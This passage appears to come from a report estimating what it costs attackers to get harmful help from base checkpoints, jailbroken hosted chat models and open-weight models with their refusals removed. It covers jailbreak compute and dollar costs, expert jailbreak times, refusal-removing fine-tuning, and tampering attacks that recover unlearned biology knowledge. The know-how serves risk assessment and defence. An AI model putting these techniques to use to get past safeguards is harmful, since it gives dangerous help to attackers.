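| Power sampling | 70.6% | 70.6% | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.0% | not tested | 35.4% | not tested |

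(Talwar and colleagues' power sampling figures are for the faster *Power-SMC* method.)

In maths, power sampling came close to reinforcement learning, but changing the temperature alone, which an attacker could do in seconds, gave more than 60% of its gain in both studies. Zhang and colleagues, whose ordinary sampling already used a low temperature, got only 2 to 4 more points from power sampling on one set of maths problems and no consistent gain on harder ones. On the harder problems, the share of their smaller model's responses that had no final answer also rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Making the model begin with "Alright", as its trained version always did, recovered 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning on those problems.

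The science results are weaker. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and no sampling method got this model above about 32%. A maths-trained version did improve from 27.8% to 38.9% in Karan and Du's tests, but sampling can't supply facts that a model never learned. Requests for technical help with physical harm are probably more like the science questions than the maths ones, so the maths gains likely overstate what an attacker would get.

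With these methods, an attacker would have fewer answers to check but still wouldn't know which ones are wrong. When the usable share rises from 50% to 71%, the average number of answers to check to find a usable one falls from 2 to 1.4. The tests also used harmless problems that models rarely refuse. If a base model refuses most harmful requests, as the Qwen3.5 base model did, its most likely answer may be a refusal, and power sampling could make refusals even more common.

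### Estimating rare answers from small tests

Developers who test a base checkpoint before release usually take far fewer samples than its users will. If none of 100 samples is usable, p could still be as high as about 3% by the same formula, and an attacker would then need only about 33 samples on average to get a usable one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate much smaller probabilities. A tester who can see a model's token probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer without waiting for it to appear. The researchers did this for many differently worded requests, then used the ten highest probabilities to predict the maximum across many more requests. They converted each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the highest values, this score rises in roughly a straight line with the logarithm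 of the number of requests, so they could extend the line to larger numbers of requests.

One study tested two Claude chat models and the base model of each. When it used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but not to set a precise limit.

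The method also covers attackers who vary their wording. If an attacker samples n requests once each, with success probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). With 1,000 wordings that each succeed 0.3% of the time, the chance is 95%, even though each wording looks safe when tested alone. Checking all 1,000 answers at ten minutes each would take the attacker 167 hours.

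A developer can make these forecasts because its testers know what harmful answer to look for, whereas an attacker who doesn't know the answer can't calculate its probability. The forecasts also assume that people keep sending the same kinds of requests. Jones and colleagues warn that real adversaries may adapt to the model, in which case the forecast would be too low.

### The cost of training a base model to follow instructions

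Light training raises the share of usable answers to every later question. The best-known demonstration is *LIMA* (2023), which trained a base model on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of requests and good responses and got competitive answers to a wide range of prompts. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the model was a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, and the project's hypothesis was that models learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining, so a few examples are enough to bring it out.

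*LIMA* reports that writing such examples takes considerable mental effort and that the resulting model is less robust than a commercial one, so an unlucky sample often gives a weak answer. *LIMIT* (2023) repeated the training on two other base models. Models trained on the 1,000 *LIMA* examples did better than models trained on larger instruction sets when GPT-4 judged the answers, but worse on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Adding 1,000 examples from the larger sets improved the results on both kinds of test.

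*LIMIT* also shows that later users can avoid most of the work of writing training examples. It reused a finished set of 1,000, which would have taken the first team 500 hours at half an hour per example. Ordinary instruction examples are harmless, and many organisations share them. An attacker would still need the computing power and the skill to run a training job.

The computing is cheap. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens, enough to go through 1,000 fairly long examples ten times, would therefore take about 4 × 10^18 operations. A data-centre graphics processor that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about three hours, costing about $12 at an assumed rent of $4 an hour. Failed runs and inefficient code could easily multiply this by ten, to about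 $120. Smaller models also need less equipment. Talwar and colleagues used a single Nvidia H200 processor for all their training, which was of a more demanding kind but on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

This estimate leaves out the attacker's own time. A machine-learning engineer might finish in an afternoon, while a novice would first have to learn how to prepare data, rent a machine and fix errors. Ready-made software and AI coding assistants probably reduce that difference, but none of these studies measured how long a novice takes.

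### Running a large model

Wang and colleagues' prompting experiments used models with at most 70 billion parameters. A more capable base checkpoint may be much larger and need expensive hardware to run. The main constraint is memory. Each parameter takes two bytes at the usual 16-bit precision, so the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model need 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes.

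A model with a trillion parameters needs 2,000 gigabytes of memory. That takes at least 15 H200 processors with 141 gigabytes each, which in practice means two servers with eight processors apiece. Compressing the weights to four bits per parameter usually reduces quality somewhat, but it cuts the memory needed to 500 gigabytes. That fits on one such server, with room for the working memory that each conversation needs. Many very large models use only some of their weights for each token, which makes them faster, but all the weights must still fit in memory.

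At the same assumed rent of $4 an hour per processor, an eight-processor server costs $32 an hour. Someone who knew how to set up a very large model could therefore ask it a few questions for less than $100. Running the server continuously for a month would cost about $23,000. These sums might deter a novice but would hardly matter to a funded group.

### What light training leaves out

Training on a thousand examples can teach a base model to answer requests, but it doesn't replace the long post-training that developers now give their chat models. That post-training teaches models to reason at length, use tools and recover from mistakes, which matter most in projects with many steps.

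*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a model to search for information. One copy of the model learned by imitating expert solutions to 200 problems, and another learned by reinforcement learning on the same problems. The original model and both copies then made 64 attempts at each of 100 questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first. The original model solved 77 questions at least once, the copy trained by imitation solved 73, and the copy trained by reinforcement learning solved 81.

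The gain from 77 to 81 came from five newly solved questions and one lost, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two training methods is more convincing. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitation-trained model missed, and missed only one that the other solved. The original model had already been through instruction training, so the result doesn't directly show what would happen to a base checkpoint, but it suggests that training on a small set of good examples can make a model worse at tasks where each step depends on earlier ones.

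Imitation can add reasoning ability if the examples contain enough of it. Yue and colleagues found that a base model solved more problems at every number of samples after training on long worked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. But this requires a stronger model that will write such solutions. If that model answers harmful requests, the attacker could use it directly. If it refuses them, the attacker has to train on harmless problems and rely on the reasoning carrying over to harmful ones.

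Reinforcement learning also requires an automatic way to score each attempt. Zhang and colleagues found that their trained model's preferred token differed from the base model's at only about 4% of positions, and that using the trained model's choices at those positions recovered about 90% of the gain. The change is small, but finding it took reinforcement learning on thousands of maths problems with known answers. Few harmful tasks outside software come with a comparable set of problems and answers. An attacker with a base model would have to build one or do without, whereas the published weights of a chat model already include whatever reasoning and tool-use training its developer gave it.

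## What it costs to get the same help from a chat model

An attacker who starts from a chat model only has to get past its safeguards, either by jailbreaking it or by removing its refusals. Researchers have measured the effort of jailbreaking in computing operations, dollars and expert hours, and how hard it looks depends a lot on which measure they use.

### The compute a jailbreak uses

*Risk Under Pressure* counts the arithmetic operations that the attacker's computers perform. Running a model with N parameters over L tokens takes about 2NL operations, so one pass of an 8-billion-parameter model over 250 tokens takes about 4 trillion. The count for each attempt includes the operations for the target model's answer, for a second model that judges whether the answer is harmful, and for the attack itself.

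The researchers measured how much computation three attacks needed. A template attack reuses prewritten wordings, a rewriting attack has another language model revise the request after each failure, and a gradient attack uses the model's weights to calculate changes to the request. The researchers ran each attack for up to ten steps on 200 harmful requests and recorded the average number of operations used per request by the point when half the requests had succeeded.

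Their most useful test for comparing base and chat models followed one 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, through its training. Tulu 3 starts as a Llama 3.1 base checkpoint, which its developers train on example answers, then on preferences between pairs of answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. The table gives the trillions of operations needed to reach 50% success, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

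| Version of Tulu 3 | Template attack | Rewriting attack | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | 9.2 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 59.3 (100%) |
| After example answers | 52.4 (50%) | not reached (42%) | not reached (31%) |
| After preference training | 40.9 (67%) | 79.9 (75%) | 521.2 (52%) |
| Final chat model | 25.7 (90%) | 72.4 (79%) | 503.6 (54%) |

Getting the same help from the final chat model took 2.8 to 8.5 times as much compute as getting it from the base checkpoint, depending on the attack. But the final model was easier to jailbreak than the version two stages earlier, so a developer who measured resistance after that first stage would have overestimated the final model's. The researchers suggest that preference data contains too few adversarial requests, and that rewarding a model only for checkable success can weaken its refusals.

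The 100% figure for the base checkpoint may overstate how often it gave useful help, because an 8-billion-parameter chat model judged every answer and could have passed rambling, useless text. The figures are better evidence that the base checkpoint rarely refuses than that it gives good help.

The differences in dollar cost are tiny. A full run of 200 requests took half an hour to an hour on a single graphics processor for the two cheaper attacks, and three to ten hours for the gradient attack. At the $4 an hour assumed earlier, the cheaper attacks cost one or two cents per request and the gradient attack costs 6 to 20 cents. An eightfold increase on a sum that small won't stop anybody. The researchers argue that defenders should aim to make attacks expensive enough to deter realistic attackers, but the cost of compute alone doesn't come close to that for any model they tested.

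The measure also combines a model's resistance with the compute needed to run it. Among Qwen2.5 chat models, the gradient attack took 20 times as much compute to reach 50% success at 7 billion parameters as at half a billion. Part of that increase arose because each step on a larger model takes more arithmetic, regardless of its resistance. The larger model was also somewhat more resistant, as the attack's success after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%. With the template attack, compute rose only 2.8-fold and success barely changed, from 99% to 94%.

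Extra safety training had mixed effects too. The researchers compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model with a version that its developers had trained further for safety using reinforcement learning. The added training raised the compute needed by 16% for the template attack and 43% for the rewriting attack, but it also raised the gradient attack's success rate after ten steps from 36% to 67%. The compute needed to break the safety-trained version varied about fivefold between types of harm, with harassment requiring the most and computer intrusion the least. The average can therefore be much higher than the compute needed for the requests a particular attacker cares about.

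All the models in these tests had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the attacks stopped after ten steps. The totals don't include human time.

### The dollars it takes to find a reusable jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the cost of a harder task on much stronger models. The attacker must find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on at least three quarters of the requests in a domain, and pays the ordinary price for access to each company's hosted model. In the July 2026 tests, the researchers randomly assembled 1,000 combinations from 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and experts assembled another 500.

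The cost estimate assumes someone works through the random combinations on a limited budget. They try each one on eight requests and drop it if it fails on more than half. They test the remaining combinations on more requests, because one that works six times out of eight may have done so by chance.

How long should that second test be? The researchers wanted a 5% chance at most of accepting a jailbreak whose true success rate is only 75%, and an 80% chance of accepting one whose true rate is 85%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives

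K = [(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 102.6,

which rounds up to 103 requests. The eight from the screening test count towards the 103. If a share s of combinations survives screening, the attacker makes 8 + 95s attempts per combination on average, and the whole search costs roughly

price per attempt × (8 + 95s) × combinations tried before one passes.

In an invented example, 10% of combinations survive screening, one in 100 is truly universal, and each attempt costs five cents. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per combination and 1,750 in all, for about $88. Without screening, the search would take 10,300 attempts and cost $515. The researchers also correct for near-duplicates. Ten working jailbreaks based on one idea are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated ones, so the estimate rises when the successes resemble each other.

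| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

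In the domains where the search succeeded, an attacker who skipped screening would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. Other choices in the cost model also change the dollar figures, but the four chat models rank in the same order under every setting the researchers tried.

"Over $14,200" means no combination worked. Even with zero successes in a large sample, the true success rate could, at 95% confidence, be as high as one that would produce about three successes on average, and the researchers use that rate to calculate the cost. They say that if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker would probably have to spend at least this much to find it. The same figure appears for every model without a success, with or without screening, so it probably reflects how much the researchers tested more than how strong any particular model is.

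Some of those blanks may also be due to grading errors. In a second round of human checks, the researchers found that their automatic grader had missed 24% of the answers that people counted as successful jailbreaks, and a third of those in biology. If that rate held in the main test, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% bar. In biology, even one that always worked would score about 67%. Grading errors can't be the whole explanation, because the same procedure found ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, the previous version. But they suggest that the real prices are lower than the published ones.

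The prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and its collection of techniques. The researchers say that for anyone else the figures are a ranking of the models, not absolute prices. The estimate excludes the time spent collecting and adapting 67 techniques and writing software to combine and grade them, which must have been worth far more than $102.

Expertise changes the result much more than money does. Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal in at least one domain for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 385 and 231 of the experts' 500. An expert's combination was about 12 times as likely to work on Grok as a random one, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini, although the experts had not tailored their set to either model. Neither set worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

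The closest equivalent to a universal jailbreak for a base model is a set of demonstrations that works across a whole domain. Wang and colleagues wrote demonstrations that worked in eight categories of harm, but nobody seems to have measured the effort of finding such demonstrations in the same way. Until someone does, claims that base models take less or more effort to exploit than hosted chat models compare a guess for base models with a measurement for chat models.

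Many attackers don't need a universal jailbreak. Someone with one question needs only one good answer, and wouldn't need most of the 103 confirmation tests. The dollar estimates fit someone who plans to ask many questions, or to sell or share the method.

### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its own specialists take to get past a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that got the earlier system to answer requests about biological misuse. Doing the same with the later system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would take far longer, but it gives no figure.

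Assuming an expert's time costs $150 an hour, ten minutes costs $25 and seven hours costs $1,050. These amounts are in roughly the same range as the prices for Grok and Gemini, and far below $14,200.

The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then, and it says the information extracted with them was nearly as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. Researchers call any loss of quality from jailbreaking the "jailbreak tax". Earlier work found a substantial tax, but FAR.AI cites newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable. If so, an attacker who gets past a strong model's safeguards can use nearly all of its capability.

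The institute later tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026. The Decoder reported that the institute's researchers needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, including in tasks where the model acts over several steps. FAR.AI tried all of its combinations on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain. These results don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI updated the model's safeguards after the institute's test and FAR.AI may have faced a stronger version. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, as a human expert constantly does. Its report describes such attacks as powerful but more complex and expensive.

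The dollar estimate for a well-defended model therefore applies to one unimaginative way of searching. A specialist may succeed with a day's work. Someone with neither the skill nor the software could pay more than any of these figures, or fail.

The time it takes to get harmful help from a chat model depends on the subject as well as the model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) put it at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Companies have put most of their effort into a few dangerous subjects, and some safeguards, such as a separate model that screens conversations, may cover only one of them. Defences against requests for help with fraud are therefore usually much weaker than those against requests for help with a pathogen. The institute also found almost no relation between how capable a model is and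 how well it resists attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation), and it attributes differences in resistance to how much work developers put into safeguards.

### Why the price differs for downloaded models

When a company hosts a model, jailbreaking it can get harder after release. OpenAI says that for GPT-5.6 it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. It also used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, or about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Few attackers can search on that scale, and once the company finds a weakness, it can fix it for all users.

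Fixes aren't always complete. After the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI made several changes, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version held up. Still, an attacker using a hosted model risks losing the jailbreak, the account or both.

When a chat model's host blocks a jailbreak, the user has to pay to find another, so part of the fixed cost becomes a recurring one. Suppose a jailbreak costs F dollars to find, the host blocks it after m useful answers, and each answer costs v dollars to generate and check. The average cost per answer is then F/m + v. If finding the jailbreak takes seven hours of expert work at $150 an hour, F is $1,050. The search then adds $21 to the cost of each answer if the jailbreak lasts for 50 answers, or 21 cents if it lasts for 5,000. A company that detects misuse quickly can therefore make a jailbreak expensive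 to use even if it was fairly easy to find.

On a hosted model, a jailbreak that circulates widely tends to stop working sooner, because companies patch the versions that spread. FAR.AI therefore expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly and adapted them instead. A published jailbreak for a downloaded model keeps working for as long as people keep that copy of the model, so new users can use it without having to develop their own.

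Downloaded models were also easier to break, by a factor of about 15 according to Davies. He gave a figure of five hours for biological misuse, so a downloaded model would take 20 minutes at that ratio, although the ratio may not hold for every subject. Once users have switched off any outside filter, only the chat model's own refusals remain, and the UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques remove those cheaply. The institute saw only limited progress in defending open-weight models, including in academic work.

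FAR.AI also warns that people stopped by one model can look for another. For someone who needs only moderately capable help, the effort required is therefore set by the easiest model that is good enough, whether hosted or downloadable. If Grok 4.5 would answer a request, Claude Fable 5's resistance doesn't keep the attacker from getting help.

### Removing a chat model's refusals

Someone who has a chat model's weights can change the model instead of looking for wordings that get past its refusals. The best-known early cost figure is from 2023, when Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed most of the refusals from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, using one graphics processor. The altered model refused about 1% of the harmful requests in two tests and kept its performance on two general benchmarks.

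The $200 paid for computing and doesn't count the researchers' hours. They already knew how to fine-tune a large model on limited hardware, which was a less common skill in 2023 than it is now. A low refusal rate also doesn't guarantee good help. When Wang and colleagues used a different procedure to fine-tune the same chat model to comply, its answers were less relevant than those of the unprepared base model.

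Light training takes roughly the same amount of compute on the chat model as on the base model, because the arithmetic is the same for either set of starting weights. The earlier estimate of $12 to $120 for a model of this size therefore applies here too.

For the largest open-weight models, hardware matters more than the amount of computation. A trillion-parameter model needs two eight-processor servers to run, and training it takes more memory. If training took four such servers a full day, renting them at $32 an hour each would cost about $3,000. The attacker would also need to know how to spread a training job over several machines, which is much harder than running a ready-made script on one. The cost would deter a casual user, but the engineering would probably deter more people.

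Preparing to remove a chat model's refusals may be a little harder than preparing to train a base model. A base model can learn from harmless examples, while removing refusals takes either a collection of harmful examples or a known technique and the ability to apply it. But an attacker who starts with the chat model keeps most of the developer's training in reasoning and tool use, which matters mainly on long projects.

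Many attackers can skip this work by downloading a chat model that someone else has already altered. Developers also alter their own models to test them, as OpenAI did with its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them.

Neither method can recover knowledge that a model never had. The UK AI Security Institute mentions early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can prevent a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones, though how precisely or effectively this works is unclear. Where it does work, an attacker would have to teach the model the missing material, and the prices above would no longer apply.

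### The safety gap

Being able to remove safeguards cheaply matters only if the model can do something dangerous without them. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model with them removed. They measured the gap in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, using questions about biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, and found that it widened as the models got larger.

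A simplified calculation explains why this would happen even if safeguards were equally good at every size. Let C be the share of dangerous questions that a model can answer correctly when it is willing, and r the share it refuses. If refusals fall evenly across the questions, the intact model gives correct answers to C(1 − r) of them. The stripped model gives correct answers to C − d, where d is any ability lost in the process. The gap is then

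(C − d) − C(1 − r) = Cr − d.

Suppose a small model can answer 40% of the questions correctly and a large one 80%, but both refuse 90% of the time. With safeguards in place, they correctly answer 4% and 8% of the questions. If removing the safeguards doesn't damage either model, their scores rise to 40% and 80%, gains of 36 and 72 percentage points. A tester who looked only at the intact models would see a 4-point difference between them and miss the 40-point difference that appears after removal.

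The calculation also shows that the gap is a poor guide when a model has almost no safeguards, because r and the gap are then both close to zero even if the model is very dangerous. A base checkpoint that rarely refuses could score well on this measure only because it has so few safeguards. Such a checkpoint is limited mostly by how badly it answers, so the natural equivalent would compare it as released with the same checkpoint after light instruction training. That difference might also grow with model size, since a larger model has more knowledge for the training to bring out.

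Attackers who want the strongest help may still prefer a jailbroken hosted model to a downloaded one with its refusals removed. NIST, the US government's standards agency, tested whether Kimi K3, a recent open-weight model, could find ways to make software run an attacker's own code, the most serious outcome in that kind of work. Kimi K3 succeeded in none of 41 attempts, while the most capable cyber models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. Removing refusals would not close that gap, though it may not last long. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute used outside data to estimate that open models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones.

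The routes are harder to rank by money and time because a few hundred dollars spent on a downloaded model and several expert hours spent on a well-defended hosted one may get an attacker different help. The hosted model's safeguards hardly matter to an attacker if the downloaded model is good enough for the task, but the downloaded model's low price is little help if it isn't.

### Which costs recur

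| Approach | Spent once | Spent again |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak a hosted chat model | Ten minutes to more than seven expert hours; or about $100 to over $14,200 in access fees for someone who already has FAR.AI's tools | Access fees and checking for each answer; a new account after a ban; a new search after a patch |
| Jailbreak a downloaded chat model | Usually less expert time than for a well-defended hosted model | Running the model and checking each answer; sometimes several attempts |
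| Remove a downloaded chat model's refusals | Under $200 of compute for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in 2023, plus skilled labour; more for very large models | Running the model and checking each answer |

Every row includes the work of checking answers, and no method of removing safeguards reduces it. At the invented rate of ten minutes per answer used earlier, checking 100 answers takes almost 17 hours, longer than the UK institute's experts took to find any of the jailbreaks described here. Getting a usable answer should take fewer checks with a chat model than with a base model, because more of the chat model's answers stay on the subject, but nobody seems to have measured the difference on harmful requests.

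For someone who wants answers to only a handful of questions from a downloaded chat model, trying a few known jailbreaks is probably quicker than removing the model's refusals. For a long project, particularly one in which the model has to act over many steps without refusing, it would make sense to remove the refusals or find a copy with them already removed.

The defender of a hosted model can keep raising the effort and money an attacker must repeatedly spend for as long as the service runs. Once a developer has published a chat model's weights, the one-time effort and money needed to get past its safeguards can only fall, as people share what they have found and hardware gets cheaper. The same is true of getting harmful help from a base checkpoint, as people share the prompts, training data and finished adaptations they make for it.

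## Worst-case tests by developers and researchers

A developer can't withdraw weights once people have copied them, so it needs to know before release what a skilled, well-funded group could do with them. OpenAI tried to find this out for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. Few other developers seem to have done the same. As far as Casper and colleagues knew in March 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski and colleagues had earlier found no sign in public disclosures of comprehensive testing after safeguard removal.

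### The attacker OpenAI assumed

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the model refused harmful requests, which doesn't measure how it behaves after an attacker changes it. The study came out alongside the model and appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

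The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good systems for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This attacker could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. At the $4 an hour assumed earlier, $1 million buys 250,000 hours on one graphics processor. That sum is more than 8,000 times the upper estimate of $120 for light training. The study doesn't report what OpenAI's own training runs cost.

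Wallace and colleagues call this attacker "realistic", and their title refers to the worst case, but neither description fits very well. Hardly any criminals have a million dollars for computing and a team that can run large-scale reinforcement learning. A government could have far more of both, and might be able to train its own model. Leaving out such a government makes some sense if the aim is to measure what the release adds, because an attacker who can build an equivalent model needs this one less.

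To remove refusals, the researchers continued the model's reinforcement learning and rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its performance on general tests such as graduate-level science questions. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and gave it specialised biology data, some of which a novice would probably have lacked the expertise to assemble. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises.

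They judged the results by the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3, one of its hosted models, to be below High in both subjects. If the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, that was evidence it was below High too.

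### Biology scores rose, mostly to just below o3

For the biology comparison, the researchers used a helpful-only version of o3, so refusals would not lower its scores. They also tested three rival open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
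| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |

Scores changed most on the long answers, where the released model scored about 0% because it refused, while the altered model beat the researchers' approximate expert score of 20%. In the test on published protocols, the 80th-percentile expert scored 54%, and the altered model still scored lower after training aimed at that skill. Taking the most common of several answers didn't help.

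Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to removing refusals and to web browsing. If they are right, an attacker with much less than a million dollars might get a large part of that improvement, because removing refusals is cheap and gpt-oss could already use a browser when OpenAI released it.

The result also depends somewhat on the choice of tests. In four further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The researchers didn't give the other open models the same malicious fine-tuning, so they underestimated what those models could do, which matters for any claim about marginal risk.

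### Cyber scores barely moved

Training slightly raised gpt-oss's score on professional-level hacking exercises, but the change was within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss did worse than o3 on these exercises. In five simulated networks, which require a chain of steps, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints.

The methods that had worked in biology helped little in the cyber tests. Removing refusals could not help because the original gpt-oss never refused in these tests. The altered model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach too early. The researchers also tried training on a stronger model's successful solutions and having gpt-oss choose among several possible next actions. No method added more than four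 percentage points.

An attacker could also just keep trying. The earlier formula for repeated attempts assumes that they are independent, but a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Wallace and colleagues therefore used

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α allows for the similarity between attempts. When α is 1, this is the ordinary formula, and a smaller α means that each retry adds less. Suppose, as an invented example, that p is 20% and the attacker wants a 75% chance. With α = 1, seven attempts are enough. With α = 0.5, it takes 39.

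The researchers estimated from their existing scores that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional exercises. Software can check the solutions, so nobody would have to read them all. They think this many attempts may be feasible for a well-funded group using its own computers to search open-source code for weaknesses. Hundreds of failed attempts on somebody else's live system would probably attract attention.

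OpenAI reports in the gpt-oss model card that the unaltered model did not reach its High thresholds in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement, and that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the adversarial fine-tuning. The results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

### Starting from a post-trained model

All this training started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks, so Wallace and colleagues didn't expect its general abilities to change much. The study measures what malicious fine-tuning adds to a model that can already reason and use tools.

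The same training would probably improve a base checkpoint much more, because the checkpoint would start with worse answers and less skill at using tools. Its final scores might still be lower, since the attacker would also have to replace the general training that OpenAI had already given gpt-oss. A seven-figure budget might pay for part of that training. The small gains for gpt-oss are therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning adds little to base checkpoints, and the final scores for gpt-oss are at best a rough guide to how capable an attacker could make a base checkpoint.

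### Why a test gives only a lower bound

A model's true worst case is the most harm an attacker could get from it with any possible attack. Testers measure only the most harm they can get with the attacks they try, so apart from measurement error, their result can't exceed the true worst case. If their result is above a danger threshold, the true worst case is too, but if it is below, a better attack might still exceed the threshold.

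Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only simple tools, and they didn't try further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, reviewed the study's methods and gave OpenAI 17 recommendations. This outside review was also limited, because OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain.

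Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much a narrow set of attacks can miss. They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model and applied eight methods of unlearning, which is further training meant to suppress particular knowledge. They saved versions at different stages and added one published by another team, for a total of 65 models. To recover the suppressed biology knowledge, they tried five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or internal activity.

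The next table gives accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing scores 25%, for the original model and four of the eight methods.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
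| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Fine-tuning a model treated with Representation Rerouting brought back most of the knowledge within 16 steps, each of which is one update to the weights, though testing with prompts alone would have suggested the knowledge was gone. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. Tamper Attack Resistance held up much better, but its model had trouble writing fluently. It scored 0.12 on a conversation test where the original scored 0.78, so it is not much help to anyone, including attackers.

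The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as much as private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gives a fairly cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might achieve, at least for models derived from this one chat model. It does not give a similarly cautious estimate of what better fine-tuning might achieve, which is what a developer about to release weights has to worry about.

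### Safeguards that failed when others tested them

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced Tamper Attack Resistance as the first method to withstand the rigorous tests its developers considered. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Qi, Wei and colleagues, uses case studies of such methods to caution against relying on them too heavily. Casper and colleagues cite this work as evidence that results can change with the attacker's training settings, and that safeguards that withstand more fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

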